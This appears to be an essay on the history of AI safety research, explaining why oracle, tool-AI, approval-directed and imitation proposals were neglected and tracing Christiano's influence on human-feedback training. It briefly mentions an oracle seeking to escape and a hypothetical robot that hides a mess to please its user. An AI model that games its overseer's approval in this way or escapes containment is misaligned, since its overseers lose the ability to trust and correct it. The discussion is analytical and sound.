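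The small sum doesn't show that the reviewers thought little of the idea. Christiano was still a student and may not have asked for more, and one project received only $20,000. The share also depends on which projects are counted. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) mentions three funded projects on learning people's preferences from their behaviour. These partly resembled Christiano's narrow value learner, though they usually aimed to learn a goal for an agent to pursue.

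Surveys of the field followed the research agendas in giving these proposals little space. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) has three sentences on approval-directed agents. It discusses oracles under "Other" and tool AI under "Alternate Views". Its diagram of the problems in nine research agendas has 48 entries, one of them for oracles and one for human imitation.

Where the ideas were published probably helped keep them marginal. The 2012 oracle paper appeared in a journal, but Karnofsky and Armstrong wrote mainly on LessWrong, and Christiano on his own blogs and Arbital. A machine-learning researcher who read only conference papers would have missed nearly all of this work. The arguments were also long. In one online exchange, a defender of act-based agents described the point under dispute as "like one step of ten" in the approach.

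People inside the field knew about these ideas, though, so obscurity can't explain their choices. Taylor and colleagues cite at least six pieces that Christiano wrote in 2015 and 2016, and Yudkowsky, one of the approach's main critics, coined the name "act-based". The people who set MIRI's agendas mostly preferred to work on something else.

### Reasons that people gave at the time

MIRI's leaders believed that an oracle or a tool would need much the same safety work as an agent, as Yudkowsky had argued in his reply to Karnofsky. A 2013 discussion shows how this belief affected MIRI's choice of research. In the transcript (MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defend their strategy to Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but MIRI didn't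 plan to work out how to make such a system safe. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing safety results to a project that had ignored safety, and he wanted researchers to design a safe system from the beginning.

Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe to put a neural network for vision, of the kind Google might build in 10 or 20 years, inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he was basically happy with this if people understood the learning algorithm and the network made no decisions about policy, but he wasn't sure anyone could do very much with it. He treated the trained network as a component and the design of the agent around it as the hard problem. In a language model run as an agent, however, the network supplies most of the ability and the program around it can be quite simple.

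Steinhardt was less convinced that safety had to come first. He suggested that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it. Developers now do something closer to this, pretraining a network and then adjusting its behaviour, although the remaining faults in their models give some support to Yudkowsky's pessimism.

People who did work on oracles often treated them as agents too. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke's paper on the counterfactual and low-bandwidth designs, deliberately assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the greatest possible reward for escaping, and has at least one answer available that would lead to its release. This assumption is sensible for testing a safety measure, but it excludes the question of whether some kinds of training would produce a predictor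 with no interest in escaping. Everitt and colleagues write that people can turn almost any AGI into an oracle by restricting its contact with the world. On that view, an oracle is a precaution applied to an AGI that somebody still has to work out how to build.

Similar doubts applied to Christiano's act-based agents. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several, including the complaint that a machine maximising predicted approval still chooses whichever action scores highest. Christiano thought his agents were different enough to change what researchers should study. MIRI wanted to settle certain deep philosophical questions before anyone built advanced AI. He replied that people might get these questions wrong with or without an act-based AI, and so could treat the questions as a separate and less urgent matter. He could understand MIRI's level of interest in them only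 if decisions about AI committed humanity for a very long time.

The belief that oracles and agents need the same work explains MIRI's choices well, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concentrated on agents for nearly the opposite reason. It said that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, usually have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that controls an industrial process can do damage that people can't correct in time. Oracles therefore got little attention both from people who thought they were as dangerous as agents and from people who thought advisory systems were fairly safe.

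Researchers also neglected oracles and tools because these systems might not last. Bostrom and Gwern both expected competition to push people towards agents. Other writers argued in 2015 that an oracle's owners would be tempted to let it act, and pointed to trading programs that already made decisions too quickly for anyone to check. If they were right, research on how to keep a tool from becoming an agent would soon be obsolete.

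Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for nanotechnology, told Everitt and colleagues in 2017 that AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process was superhuman, without any part of it being an agent. They answered that competing organisations might be unable to resist building an agent, and that a collection of tools might behave like an agent anyway.

The spread of coding agents has largely confirmed the prediction that agents would outcompete systems that don't act. But that prediction has two weaknesses as a reason for neglecting the seven proposals. It doesn't apply to approval-directed agents or imitation learners, which were always meant to act. And if people made agents out of predictors, the predictors' faults would still matter after agents prevailed.

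People also doubted that imitation could produce capable enough systems. Taylor and colleagues thought that copying an engineer might be harder than engineering, and Christiano reported that many safety researchers ignored imitation because they expected it to stop at human level. MIRI's standards were another obstacle. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than those of 2016, with guarantees as strong as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes," which nobody could promise for a network trained to copy people.

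The evidence at the time was mixed. Everitt and colleagues report that a helicopter program that inferred its goals from a human pilot's flying came to fly better than the pilot. But they add that such a program's knowledge of a person's goals can't be better than the data it learned from. MIRI's machine-learning agenda included imitation despite doubts about it, and those doubts were no reason to neglect approval-directed agents, which Christiano expected to outperform their overseers.

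### Explanations that rely on hindsight

In hindsight, the success of reinforcement learning seems to have shaped what people studied, although nobody in these documents cites it as a reason to ignore imitation or oracles. DeepMind's programs learned to play Atari games from the score alone, and in 2016 AlphaGo defeated a world champion at Go. Amodei and colleagues listed "the increasing promise of reinforcement learning" first among the trends that made their problems urgent, and most of their examples involve a cleaning robot that learns from rewards. In 2018, Everitt and colleagues called reinforcement learning the most promising framework for developing AGI.

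They also adopted Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Someone who starts from this definition will naturally expect AI to advance through programs that win games. A program that predicts text doesn't achieve goals under this definition until someone gives it a goal and a way to act.

This explanation works for 2016 to 2018 but not for earlier years. MIRI's 2014 agenda neglected the same ideas, yet it mentions reinforcement learning mostly to criticise it. The Go result could also have drawn attention to imitation, since AlphaGo first learned by predicting human moves. And Christiano used reinforcement learning to test part of his own proposal, because his experiments with human feedback needed an algorithm that could learn from a reward.

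A related explanation is that nobody had a general predictor to study. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that, without working designs for machines smarter than people, it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the work of making them safe, so they chose questions they expected to arise for almost any advanced system. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and there was no general oracle or imitator to experiment on. They mentioned a language model only as a program that might produce offensive text that it rated, with high confidence, as harmless.

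Language had become only slightly more prominent by May 2018, a month before OpenAI published its first GPT model. Everitt and colleagues chose AlphaZero, which could play several board games, to illustrate the trend towards general AI. They also reported an argument that an AGI would need to understand language to use human knowledge, so machines that understood language would be a sign that AGI was near. But they put this argument in their discussion of when AGI might arrive, and it didn't affect what they wrote about how people might build one.

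The lack of a working predictive system explains the shortage of experiments better than the shortage of theory. Nobody had a superintelligent agent to study either, yet people developed theories about one, and they could have done the same for predictors. Soares and Fallenstein begin with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, then observe that intelligence is "not simply an induction problem", because an agent must also act, and move on to Hutter's ideal agent. Christiano's work on the universal prior shows how much there was to say about the predictor itself.

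Some people later asked whether safety researchers should have seen language models coming. In one online discussion, a participant pointed out that a few people, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had long expected neural networks to keep improving as they grew. The participant called this a fringe theory that turned out to be correct. Another participant imagined a tiny safety organisation that had spent 2010 studying scaled-up versions of that year's best AI. It might have attracted money and talented people, then moved to neural networks when they began to outperform other approaches. Or it might have been ridiculed by 2015 and discredited the whole subject. With several approaches to AI competing in 2010, research that didn't depend on any of them was a reasonable choice, even though it led people away from the approach that succeeded.

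The last explanation is that very few people were involved. Christiano wrote three of the seven proposals and independently used a device much like the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong had a part in two, and Karnofsky was running a charity evaluator. When Karnofsky asked during the 2013 discussion what Christiano was doing for MIRI, Muehlhauser said that Christiano was developing a piece of mathematical logic from a workshop, had just given a talk on it at Harvard, and was writing it up for a journal. Christiano had the most ideas about predicting and imitating people, but he was spending at least part of his time on MIRI's other questions. A commenter who opposed MIRI's doing any AI research could name only Christiano's approach as another approach to safety that was "somewhat developed".

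A shortage of people would explain why there was little research overall, but not why so small a share of it concerned these proposals. The shortage was also less severe by 2015, when nearly 300 applicants competed for the Future of Life Institute's grants. Still, with so few researchers, each idea depended heavily on what one or two people decided to do next. MIRI's work on imitation shrank when a handful of staff changed their plans in 2017, and work on approval-direction moved to a leading AI company when Christiano took a job there.

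### The case that the ideas were not marginal

That move underlies the opposing view that Christiano's act-based ideas were never marginal in any way that matters. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies now use some form of it on most of the assistants they sell. Very few ideas from the AI safety literature of 2014 have had as much practical effect. If influence is measured by what people build, it is a mistake to conclude from counts of grants and headings that his ideas were marginal.

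Even the documents that seem to ignore the proposals contain good evidence for this. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and its section on oversight draws heavily on one of his informal essays. The section discusses how to train an agent on measures such as how happy the user would be with a result after spending a few hours looking at it in detail. This is very close to what Arthur, the approval-directed agent, tries to predict about Hugh. Nobody can spend hours on every result, so the agent receives the true rating for only a small fraction of its attempts and has to learn which signals that are easier to collect predict that rating.

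Suppose a cleaning robot gets a detailed inspection after one job in ten, and on the other nine has only the user's first reaction to go by. It could please the user by sweeping a mess under the rug. But if it did this regularly, it would learn from the inspections that a pleased user no longer meant a clean room, and would stop relying on the user's reaction. Amodei and colleagues suggest a simple first experiment in which a program learns to balance a pole while seeing its reward on only a random 10% of attempts. The random checks resemble Christiano's counterfactual oversight, the subject of his $50,000 grant.

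Christiano's ideas also spread through people who read his work or talked to him. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that conversations with him inspired some of their topics. Leike and colleagues, whose 2018 paper defended learning a reward from human judgements, say they built on earlier work including MIRI's machine-learning agenda and a 2017 work by Christiano. One researcher who later looked for alternatives to goal-directed AI said that approval-directed agents had been a big influence. A later MIRI-supported comparison of plans for building safe advanced AI has two headings for versions of Christiano's bootstrapping that rely on imitation and one for a version that relies on approval.

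This view explains how an idea could matter so much with so little money and so few citations. Christiano didn't have to persuade the field, because he could continue the work himself with people who knew how to train neural networks. The view also explains why the 2017 paper on human preferences could continue the approach without citing the 2014 essay.

But the view is strongest for approval-directed agents. It is weaker for imitation learners, which resemble methods that machine-learning researchers already used, and it doesn't apply to tool AI or to the definitions of 2011 and 2012. Oracles had a revival in 2025, when Bengio and colleagues cited both the 2012 and the 2017 oracle papers, but language models were already in wide use by then.

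This account may also give Christiano too much credit for human feedback. Taylor and colleagues point to TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, in which a program learns to seek a person's immediate approval. TAMER was similar to the approval-directed agent and already worked five years before Christiano's essay. In 2017, another group used a related method to teach a program the Atari game Bowling with 15 minutes of human feedback. Somebody would probably have tried human feedback on language models without Christiano, although perhaps later or with less attention to safety.

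Companies adopted Christiano's use of human judgement, but developers who train models on long tasks have mostly given up his other main safeguard, an agent that doesn't plan for later rewards. Language models got their general knowledge from pretraining, not human feedback, and pretraining didn't come from any of the seven proposals.

The two sides are partly describing different years. Act-based agents were a minority interest among safety researchers in 2016, but human feedback no longer was by 2023. The survey by Everitt and colleagues, which appeared between these dates, has a full paragraph on Christiano's experiments with video clips in its discussion of how to learn a reward function. It covers approval-directed agents in three sentences a page later, under a separate heading, and does not connect the two.
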